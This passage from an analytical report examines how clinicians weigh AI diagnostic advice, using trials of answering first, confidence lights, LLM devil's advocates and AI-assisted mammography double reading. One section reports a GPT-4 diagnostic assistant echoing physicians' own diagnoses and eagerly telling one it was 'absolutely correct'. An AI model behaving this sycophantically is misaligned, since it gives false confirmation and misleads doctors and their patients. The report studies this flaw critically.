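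The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 per cent of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI.

Fogliato and colleagues don't say how many of these changes were improvements, so judgement retained can only be estimated from their other figures. Measured against the majority view of an earlier panel, the AI was right on 94 per cent of findings and the eight radiologists on 90 per cent, and the radiologists' final answers agreed with the AI's on 89 per cent. This means that only the radiologist was right in roughly 370 final answers and only the AI in roughly 790. Radiologists changed their answer to match the AI's 65 times. Judgement retained was therefore at least about 85 per cent, which assumes that all 65 changes abandoned a correct reading. If all 65 corrected a mistake instead, the radiologists accepted at most about 8 per cent of the correct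 advice that contradicted them.

The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, who also answered first, were about as unlikely to change their answers. If she switched at their rates, the clinician in the 400-case example would be right in about 305 cases, compared with 300 without advice and 360 if she always followed it. Answering first may protect her judgement so strongly that the hospital gains almost no accuracy from the software.

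Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start followed them more than those who gave their own answers first. The software put a red triangle beside a finding when its confidence reached 60 per cent. The first group reported 20 per cent of the findings that the AI rated just below this threshold and 48 per cent of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Those who answered first, and seldom revised their answers, showed a jump of 15 points. The triangle's effect therefore probably explains about half of the 28 points, and real differences between the findings explain the rest.

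That effect was nearly absent for findings that call for immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it in 67 per cent of readings if they saw the advice immediately and 65 per cent if they answered first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76 per cent with immediate advice and 65 per cent when radiologists answered first. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more of their own effort into the dangerous findings. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

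On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who saw the AI's advice immediately were right 62 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 66 per cent for those who gave their own answer first. When the AI was right, the figures were 96 and 94 per cent. There were so few radiologists that the difference on wrong advice could easily be chance.

Answering first also seemed to make radiologists less interested in a colleague's view. For each finding, they could say they would want a second opinion. When they had reported something the AI hadn't flagged, those who answered first wanted one in 6 per cent of cases, and those who saw the advice immediately wanted one in 11 per cent. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 9 and 22 per cent. A radiologist who has committed to an answer may feel less need to check it. But some of the radiologists never asked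 for a second opinion, and with groups of only eight and eleven, a few such people could account for much of the difference.

A hospital that wants accuracy above all may therefore find other arrangements more useful. Cabitza and colleagues compared several ways of using AI in four kinds of medical test. Immediate advice was the most accurate for ECGs, at 82 per cent. For MRI scans, X-rays and endoscopy, the most accurate protocol hid the AI's answer from the first reader and brought in another person if the reader and the AI disagreed. It reached 85 to 89 per cent. Answering first and then seeing the advice was not the most accurate option for any of the tests. We can't calculate judgement retained from these accuracy figures, although any study in which people answer first collects the data needed.

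### Two opinions side by side

Fogliato's radiologists saw little more than the AI's yes-or-no answer and its confidence, which gave them few reasons to change their minds. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions that turned GPT-4 into a diagnostic partner that compares the physician's reasoning with its own. They tested it with 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, who each had an hour for up to six written cases.

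Forty-three physicians got the AI's opinion second. They worked as follows:

1. The physician read the case, used ordinary references, and wrote down three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps.
2. She pasted the case and her answers into the system.
3. The system gave its own analysis, then a table showing which diagnoses came from her, from the AI or from both, with a short critique of each.
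4. She could discuss the case with the system, and then kept or revised her answers.

The other 27 physicians pasted in only the case and read the AI's analysis before writing their answers. They could ask for the comparison table afterwards.

Graders who didn't know how each answer was produced gave an average of 85 per cent to physicians who saw the AI's opinion before answering and 82 per cent to those who saw it after giving a first answer. The difference could be due to chance. The second group's first answers, made with only conventional resources, averaged 75 per cent, significantly lower than both other scores. The trial had no separate group working without AI, so some of the improvement from 75 to 82 may come from looking at the case twice. Physicians who knew that help was coming may also have tried less hard the first time.

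Everett and colleagues separately analysed the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of an answer that a doctor would act on. Physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 per cent better on these than those who saw it second. Among those who saw it second, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8 per cent. (The paper lists another 83 as unchanged, for a total of 147 cases instead of 146.) Eleven of the 12 drops were of a single point out of four, so some may reflect the graders' judgement more than the physician's.

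The trial by Everett and colleagues is weak evidence that the AI should give its advice first, because they did not deliberately include wrong advice and the AI was good at these cases. The paper reports the AI's score without a physician as 90 per cent in the abstract, 87 in the results and a median of 89.5 in the discussion. The 90 is probably the median rounded up. On any of these figures, a physician who copied the AI would have done at least as well as the average physician who worked with it. In such a trial, whichever procedure makes physicians defer more to the AI will tend to look better, and Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI is more persuasive when its advice comes first.

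For the same reason, the trial didn't measure judgement retained. The closest substitute is the number of perfect scores on the decisions a doctor would act on. Physicians who saw the AI second had 61 of these before they saw it. At most 12 of the 61 can have lost points afterwards, so they kept at least 80 per cent. But the AI presumably agreed with many of those answers, and keeping an answer that the AI supports takes little independence.

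The results look much better than those of Goh and colleagues' earlier trial, in which ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly help physicians on the same six cases. Everett and colleagues credit the new design. They may be right, but neither of their groups used ordinary GPT-4, and their participants had more experience with generative AI. Only 8 per cent had never used it, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial.

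### An assistant that repeats the physician

Comparing two opinions is most useful when they are independent. Everett and colleagues instructed the system to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. But the text it received already included those answers, and after reading the transcripts, the researchers suspected that its analysis drew on them.

To check, the researchers matched 29 analyses in which the AI came second with 29 of the same cases in which it came first, before it had been given any answers. They counted how often the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. It did so in 3 per cent of analyses when the AI came first and 48 per cent when it came second. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24 to 52 per cent. The sample covers only two of the study's six cases, and another language model judged which diagnoses matched. Still, both groups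 used the same cases, so the 45-point gap is hard to explain unless the AI was echoing the physicians.

Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. One physician in the trial pointed out that a patient the system had described as feverish had a temperature of only 99.6 °F (37.6 °C). The system replied that the physician was "absolutely correct". The physician was right, but a system that agreed just as readily with a mistaken one would be of little use as a check.

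When the AI echoes the clinician, their agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, which adds to the problem of false confirmation. In the 400-case example, an assistant that always repeated the clinician's diagnosis would confirm all 100 of her mistakes. The comparison table could make this worse, because it would credit a diagnosis to "both" when the AI had taken it from her.

A fairly simple technical remedy is for the hospital's software to send the model the case without the physician's answers, store the result, and reveal it only after she has committed to her own. A separate request could then compare her answers with the model's. She would still have to be careful with the case description, since someone who suspects a heart attack may leave out findings that suggest another diagnosis.

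### Arguments in place of a verdict

Another option, proposed by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, is to give the clinician two competing diagnoses, each with an argument in its favour, and let her decide between them as a court would. Either a single system presents both sides, or two systems each argue for a different diagnosis.

The idea belongs to a family of proposals for software that helps people weigh hypotheses or presents them with counterarguments. Suppose a breathless patient might have pneumonia or heart failure. A conventional system would output "pneumonia, 80 per cent" with an explanation. A judicial one would list the fever and cough as evidence for pneumonia and the swollen ankles as evidence for heart failure. This output contains no decision for the clinician to accept.

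The format could still lead her into a new error if both diagnoses are wrong. If the patient has a blood clot in the lung, for example, a clinician who suspected it now has two fluent reasons to drop it. Naming two options may also suggest that there are no others. Clinicians who rely too little on the system could benefit less from this format than from a plain recommendation, because it doesn't show them which diagnosis the system's evidence favours.

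Fregosi and colleagues were still collecting data from medical students and clinicians in Milan when they published the proposal. Each participant gets single recommendations for the first five cases and competing diagnoses for the next five, so practice may affect the comparison. Participants don't record a diagnosis before they see the advice, so the study can't measure how much of their own judgement they retain. It measures their sense of agency with statements such as "I regard the decisions I reached through the system as entirely my own," but a clinician could agree with that after anchoring on the software's answer.

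### A traffic light for the advice

Reliability cues indicate how far the clinician should trust the advice, without changing the advice itself. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each worked on six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the six cases, the researchers had planted serious errors, as in their earlier trial.

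Half of the design was a general warning. Physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests. The other half concerned the case in front of them. Three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the physician saw the average as a number and a coloured light. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the colours follow these rules:

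| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues' abstract gives this result for all six cases combined, so the cues could also have helped physicians accept good advice. If the cues made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the three flawed ones was about 15 points. The trial as registered doesn't ask physicians for a diagnosis before they open the recommendation, so judgement retained can't be calculated from it.

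The case-specific rating is in principle the more useful half, because a system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to a single disagreement.

A clinician may, however, defer to the light. A physician uses her own judgement if she sees a red light, returns to the patient's history and notices an overlooked drug, but if she rejects the advice simply because the light is red, she has left the decision to three more language models. The trial's scores give some reason to think that red lights led physicians to reason for themselves. A red light contains no diagnosis, so to score well after rejecting the advice, a physician still had to find the right answer and supply the evidence for it. A green light requires no such work and encourages her to stop checking, even when the advice is wrong and several models have endorsed it.

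How often that would happen depends on whether the models miss the same errors. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the same model that wrote the recommendations. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to catch, because a person inserted them into advice that another model would probably have written differently. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own on a hard case, the other models may also judge it correct.

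Good advice can also get a red light. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90 per cent. A recommendation with an average rating of 89 gets a red light, although it is very probably right if the ratings are accurate. Physicians who rejected every red-light recommendation would lose a good deal of sound advice.

A further trial could assign the light at random, so that it is sometimes wrong, to test whether physicians defer to it or use their own judgement. They would record a diagnosis before seeing the recommendation and its light. If they dropped correct diagnoses when wrong advice came with a green light, they would be following the light, but if they still caught the error, the light would be supporting their judgement without replacing it.

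### What friction costs

Busy clinicians will work around a procedure that wastes their time, so the burden it places on them affects whether it protects anyone. The table compares three of the studies, with the more demanding procedure first in each pair of figures.

| Study | Time | Users' opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, forcing designs against immediate advice | 30 extra seconds per question in the waiting design | complexity rated 2.95 against 2.64 out of 5 |
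| Fogliato and colleagues, answering first against immediate advice | about three minutes per image in both | AI useful for 17% of images against 36% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second against AI first | 688 seconds per case against 631 | 98% enjoyed using it against 96% |

The extra minute in the last row could be due to chance. It grew to a minute and a half, and became statistically significant, when Everett and colleagues left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. At that rate, a doctor with twenty such cases a day would spend an extra half hour on them.

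Fogliato and colleagues had expected answering first to take longer. They think it didn't because the radiologists who answered first barely looked at the AI's results, whereas the others may have considered them more carefully. They also suggest that the ratings were low because the procedure makes people reopen a task they have just finished. If so, the time saved and the poor opinion of the AI have the same cause, and both are signs that radiologists are making little use of the advice.

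Users' approval of a procedure is a poor guide to whether it protects them from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Almost all the physicians in Everett and colleagues' study said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses, including those whose AI had often repeated their own ideas. But hospitals can't ignore approval, since people may refuse to use a system they dislike. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies cognitive forcing to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can add to mental load and worsen performance.

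Cusacovich and colleagues simulated live consultations, which leave little room for a pause. They conclude that an assistant's value may depend on how its output fits into the doctor's reasoning as well as on how good the model is. Withholding the assistant's suggestions until the doctor has named a diagnosis would protect her first impression, but a reminder to ask about chest pain could then come too late, after the patient has left.

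Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the AI's advice immediately and asking radiologists for written reasons only when they disagree with it on a serious finding. This would add work in very few cases, but it would make agreeing easier than disagreeing, as do hospital rules that require a reason only for overrides. Also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements would reduce that incentive.

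Buçinca and colleagues would save the strongest forcing procedures for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Those cases are hard to identify in advance. One obvious approach is to use the procedures when the AI's confidence is low, but this would miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence, which clinicians are most likely to accept.

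## Procedures that bring in another person

A clinician who answers first, or waits for the advice, is still working alone with the software. Breast screening programmes in many European countries have two people read every scan, and they had a fixed procedure for handling disagreements before AI was available. Their records show how a group of colleagues responds to an algorithm's opinion.

### Two readers and a meeting

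Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe how the German programme works for women aged 50 to 69:

1. Two radiologists independently read four X-ray images, two of each breast.
2. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman's result is normal.
3. If either of them does, both readers and a head radiologist discuss the images at a consensus conference.
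4. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound, and sometimes a biopsy.

The independent readings are called double reading. The conference is a form of arbitration, the use of a meeting or a third reader to settle a disagreement between two readers.

The conference's main effect is to reduce false alarms. In Eisemann and colleagues' study of 461,818 women, 11.8 per cent had their images discussed at a conference, 4.2 per cent had to come back for tests, and 0.6 per cent had cancer. Nearly two-thirds of the women whose images were discussed were thus cleared at the conference. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* reports on a study that didn't use AI, in which consensus review lowered recalls without affecting the number of cancers found.

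But people in a meeting can also dismiss a correct suspicion. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next, in a Swiss programme. In 26.1 per cent of them, radiologists had noticed something at the previous screening and discussed it at a conference. They had ordered further tests in 13.5 per cent of all the interval cancers and found no cancer. In the remaining 12.6 per cent, about one in eight, they had dropped the concern without further tests, although the abnormality may not always have been where the cancer later appeared.

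### Where the algorithm can go

Software can replace one of the two readers. ScreenTrustCAD tested this with 55,581 women at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm in 2021 and 2022, according to AuntMinnie. Two radiologists and an AI system read every scan, and a flag from any of them sent it to a consensus discussion. This let the researchers work out what each combination of readers would have found. One radiologist plus the AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, with 4 per cent fewer recalls.

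Software can also determine how many people read a scan. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI, which scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Screening with AI reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

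*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, presented MASAI's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for those screened without it. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* treats this as a reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent, and it narrowly did so. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, which is better evidence of a benefit. It correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

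In MASAI's AI group, only one radiologist read most women's mammograms, so there was no second reader to disagree. The trial's accuracy figures can't show how often the radiologist abandoned a correct reading because of the AI's score or marks.

The German study, PRAIM, kept both radiologists and used the software as a check on them. The software tagged 57 per cent of the scans in the reading queue as normal. It also provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 per cent. The radiologist first read the scan without a warning, and if she called it normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

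After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled about the same number of women. The study was not randomised, and radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. Some used it for scans tagged normal and then switched to other software for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this, and several checks gave similar results, but a randomised trial would be more convincing. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, which makes the software.

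The safety net makes the radiologist answer first, so we can estimate judgement retained:

| Safety net in PRAIM | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts shown after a radiologist called the scan normal | 2,233 |
| Alerts the radiologist accepted | 1,077 |
| Accepted alerts that led to a recall | 541 |
| Accepted alerts that led to a cancer diagnosis | 204 |

Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers, though the other reader may have caught some of them. In the remaining 2,029 alerts, nobody found cancer. Radiologists kept their "normal" reading for 1,156 of these, or 57 per cent, and abandoned it for 873. If some of the rejected alerts were missed cancers, the share of correct readings that radiologists kept was slightly below 57 per cent. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

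Abandoning a correct reading did less harm here than it would on a ward, because accepting an alert only sent the scan to the conference. In 536 of the 873 cases, the woman was never recalled. Individual radiologists often accepted wrong alerts, but the arrangement still raised accuracy because colleagues corrected most of the resulting mistakes.

The "normal" tags have no such protection if both readers trust them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans without a tag or alert. They may have needed less time for easy scans, or the tag may have made them look less carefully. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tags may exploit automation bias, but think this could help by preventing needless recalls. Radiologists still found 20 cancers in scans the software had tagged normal.

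### Scans that only the software flagged

If radiologists believed that the computer knows best, their meetings should give extra weight to the scans it flags. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2025) compared how meetings in Stockholm handled scans flagged by different readers. The analysis covered 54,991 women, of whom 5,489 had a scan that went to discussion.

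| Who flagged the scan | Scans discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 |

The meetings recalled women three times as often when one radiologist had flagged the scan as when only the AI had. Yet recalls based on the AI's flag were more than six times as likely to find cancer. There were a third as many of these recalls, but they found twice as many cancers.

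This is the opposite of deference to the software, which would have led the meeting to recall many of the women the software flagged and find few cancers among them. In a passage that appears in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Dembrower and colleagues suggest that radiologists relied differently on flags from the AI than on flags from a colleague. They warn that this may reduce the benefit of AI in screening.

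The numbers are evidence of under-reliance on the AI, but not proof. Suppose that 86 of the AI-only scans looked worrying once somebody pointed to the right spot, and the other 1,800 plainly showed old scars or harmless cysts. Radiologists with no prejudice against software would recall the 86, find many cancers and clear the rest. The share of recalled women who had cancer doesn't show how strict the radiologists at the meeting were in borderline cases. Dembrower and colleagues also acknowledge that scans flagged only by the AI may contain signs less obvious to a radiologist.

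To establish under-reliance, we would need to know how many of the 1,800 women whom the meetings cleared after an AI-only flag had cancer. The researchers planned to look for interval cancers in these women and in the 1,595 cleared after a flag from one radiologist.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison with Stockholm. The study added AI as a third reader for 15,356 women in Germany. By subtraction from the published totals, the AI alone flagged 861 scans, and the conference recalled 149 of these women (17 per cent) and found 10 cancers, or 1.2 per 100 flags, compared with 1.0 in Stockholm. The German conference recalled nearly four times as large a share of the women but found only slightly more cancers per flag, which is some evidence that the Stockholm meetings didn't miss many. However, the studies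 used different software and different women, and the numbers of cancers are small.

If the Stockholm meetings had treated the AI's flags like a single radiologist's and recalled 14.2 per cent of the women flagged only by the AI, they would have recalled about 181 more women. If these women had cancer as often as those recalled after one radiologist's flag, the meetings would have found about six more cancers, and about 175 women without cancer would have had further tests. So under-reliance is the more likely interpretation, but it may have done only modest harm.

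The meetings also seem to have given too little weight to the absence of an AI flag. When both radiologists flagged a scan and the AI didn't, the meeting recalled more than half of the women and found cancer in only 9 of 360. The radiologists' agreement was much weaker evidence of cancer than the recall rate suggests, though nine cancers are still reason not to ignore such scans.

Four things may explain why these radiologists resisted the AI when clinicians in several experiments readily followed wrong advice. They had read the scans without seeing the AI's results, so it couldn't anchor their first impressions. For every AI-only flag, two colleagues had already called the scan normal. About 99 of every 100 such flags led to no cancer diagnosis, so people at the meetings may have become used to dismissing them. And a radiologist who flags a scan can explain what worried her if she attends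 the meeting, whereas the software can only mark a spot.

### Scripts for objecting

A consensus conference sets aside time to discuss disagreements, but on a ward, a nurse who doubts a sepsis score usually has to interrupt someone to say so. TeamSTEPPS, a training programme that AHRQ developed with the US Department of Defense, teaches two ways to raise such concerns. Under the two-challenge rule, a person whose concern gets no proper answer states it again and, if that fails too, takes it to someone with more authority. The other method uses three increasingly serious phrases: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue".

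Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient, did something similar without a script, and a physician happened to overhear him. Under the two-challenge rule, he would have had someone to call next. The charge nurse would also have known that a second objection isn't insubordination, which may matter more to a junior nurse who would otherwise have given in.

The scripts were designed for disagreements between people, so the nurse has to challenge the colleague who is relying on the score, and he may reply that the computer is usually right. She therefore needs a specific reason, such as the dialysis catheter, as well as the right phrase. The scripts also can't help if nobody doubts the advice.

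Bienefeld and colleagues counted doubts in their simulated intensive care teams but didn't compare teams with and without a script. To test a script against algorithmic advice, researchers could train a random half of simulated teams to use it, give every team the same wrong score and count how often anyone objected. They should also count how often the treatment changed, because a team can hear an objection without acting on it.

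A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause in which the team asks what else could be wrong with the patient and which findings don't fit the diagnosis. When AI is involved, the team could also ask what they would think if the software had given no answer. Because the pause happens at a set time, such as before a patient goes home, it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a disagreement. It could therefore catch false confirmations, which arbitration misses.

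Pausing every time the clinician and the algorithm agree would take a lot of time. In the 400-case example, they agree 280 times and are both wrong in 10 of those cases, so the team would hold 28 pauses for each mistake it had a chance of catching. Reserving time-outs for decisions that are dangerous or hard to reverse makes more sense. A trial would also have to check whether the pause makes people drop good advice, as it would for the waiting designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested.

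### Appointing an opponent

A group can also ask one member to act as devil's advocate and argue against whatever the others favour. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, review earlier research in which this led groups to re-examine their views more often and make better decisions. But people argue less persuasively for a view they don't hold, and they may worry that the group will resent them. A language model has no standing in the group to lose, so Chiang and colleagues used one as the devil's advocate.

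The study's 350 participants were members of the public, mostly in groups of three, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each person made a prediction, saw an AI system's prediction, and discussed the case with the group before deciding again. The majority decided the group's final answer. GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate against the AI system in some groups and against the group's own majority in others. It either asked three critical questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion. A control group had no devil's advocate.

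Only the version that argued against the AI system throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. The improvement was small and barely significant (P = 0.047). With four versions compared with the control group, there was nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would do this well by luck. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice. The gain came mainly from defendants like those in the AI system's training data. There was no reliable gain for the kind of defendant missing from that data, for whom the system was right only 37.5 per cent of the time.

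Participants in the most accurate groups also felt least successful. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' contributions at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in the control group. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable. Some people stopped listening when the devil's advocate repeated itself.

A devil's advocate who always opposes the algorithm doesn't help clinicians tell when it is wrong. In the 400-case example, the advocate would argue against 360 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. Clinicians would soon learn that the advocate was usually mistaken, and they might ignore the objections in the 40 cases where they needed them. The advocate would be more useful if they objected only when they had found something specific, such as a test result that didn't fit the algorithm's answer.

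Software might also help junior staff disagree with senior staff. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" to discuss decisions such as whom to promote. When a language model raised counterarguments of its own, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another version, the junior could also send the model a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors then participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

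That result should make hospitals cautious about anonymous channels for reporting doubts about an algorithm. If software passed on Hart's warning, his colleagues would see one computer message contradicting another and wouldn't know that an experienced nurse had looked at the patient. The counterarguments seem more promising. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior said of an AI devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another saw no point in the extra effort if it didn't change the decision. Neither study involved clinicians or a decision about a patient.

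### What a colleague's time buys

Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, every disagreement goes to a colleague, so there would be 120 consultations in the 400-case example. If each took ten minutes, a second physician would spend 20 hours on them, compared with about 67 hours to review all 400 cases. A doctor who sees 20 such patients a day would ask for help six times and take up an hour of her colleague's day.

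The hospital's benefit from those 20 hours depends on how the colleague decides. The table assumes that her errors are independent of everyone else's, except in the third row, where she always follows the algorithm.

| Who settles the 120 disagreements | Consultations | Final accuracy | First clinician's 30 correct judgements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the clinician always defers | 0 | 90% | 0 |
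| A colleague who is right 75% of the time | 120 | 90% | 22 or 23 |
| A colleague who always sides with the algorithm | 120 | 90% | 0 |
| A specialist who is right 90% of the time | 120 | 94.5% | 27 |

An equally good colleague preserves most of the first clinician's correct judgements, but the hospital makes as many mistakes as if the clinician had always deferred to the algorithm, because the colleague rejects good advice as often as she preserves a correct judgement. To improve accuracy, the hospital needs someone better at these cases, or two physicians who reach a better answer by discussing them. The 90 per cent figure for the specialist may be too optimistic, because cases that mislead an algorithm often mislead people too, as Berger and colleagues' data suggested.

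A colleague who simply follows the algorithm would also be right 90 per cent of the time, so her accuracy alone would not reveal what she was doing. This is a real possibility if she knows the algorithm's answer. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, the radiologists could see the AI's results at the consensus conference, and the researchers can't rule out that this biased the decisions. Stockholm's figures suggest that knowing where a flag came from can also lead people to discount it. A hospital could have the colleague record her own opinion before she learns the algorithm's answer or the first physician's, and then discuss the case with the first physician.

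Screening programmes send fewer cases to arbitration than the example does, because most mammograms are clearly normal. Stockholm's meetings covered 10 per cent of scans, even with three readers. But adding an algorithm can sharply increase the load, as in Lehnen and colleagues' study, where the number of cases at the conference rose from 1,403 to 2,264. The 861 extra discussions yielded 10 cancers, or one for every 86. Nine of the ten were invasive cancers of a type that tends to grow slowly, so some might never have caused harm.

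PRAIM's safety net found one cancer for every 11 alerts, and the share of women whose scans went to a conference hardly changed. One reason is that the safety net was set to flag only the most suspicious 1.5 per cent of scans, whereas the AI in Lehnen and colleagues' study flagged 8 per cent. Hospitals can therefore limit disagreements by choosing a stricter threshold, but the software will then miss more cancers.

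Breast screening programmes may have little choice about dropping the second reader. Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply, which is one reason to use software to reduce their reading workload. But dropping the second reader also removes someone who might have disagreed. Programmes could use some of the time saved for a second look at scans where the remaining radiologist and the software differ.

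Emergencies leave less time to consult another person. A mammogram can wait for a meeting, but a patient with suspected sepsis may not be able to wait for a colleague who is in the operating theatre. The physician can sometimes start a treatment that is easy to stop and phone a colleague while it runs. But even a treatment that is easy to stop can do harm, as the fluids could have done to Hart's patient. For alerts that are common and urgent, a hospital would need to decide beforehand who answers the phone and what staff should do if nobody does.

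Frequent disagreements also wear people out. A colleague who takes six calls a day may start siding with the algorithm to save time if the first physician was usually wrong, or dismissing its alarms if most were false. A hospital can check for both habits by counting how often the colleague sides with the software and later finding out who was right in a sample of cases. Without this check, the hospital shouldn't treat a fall in disagreements as an improvement, because software that shares more of the clinicians' errors also disagrees with them less often.
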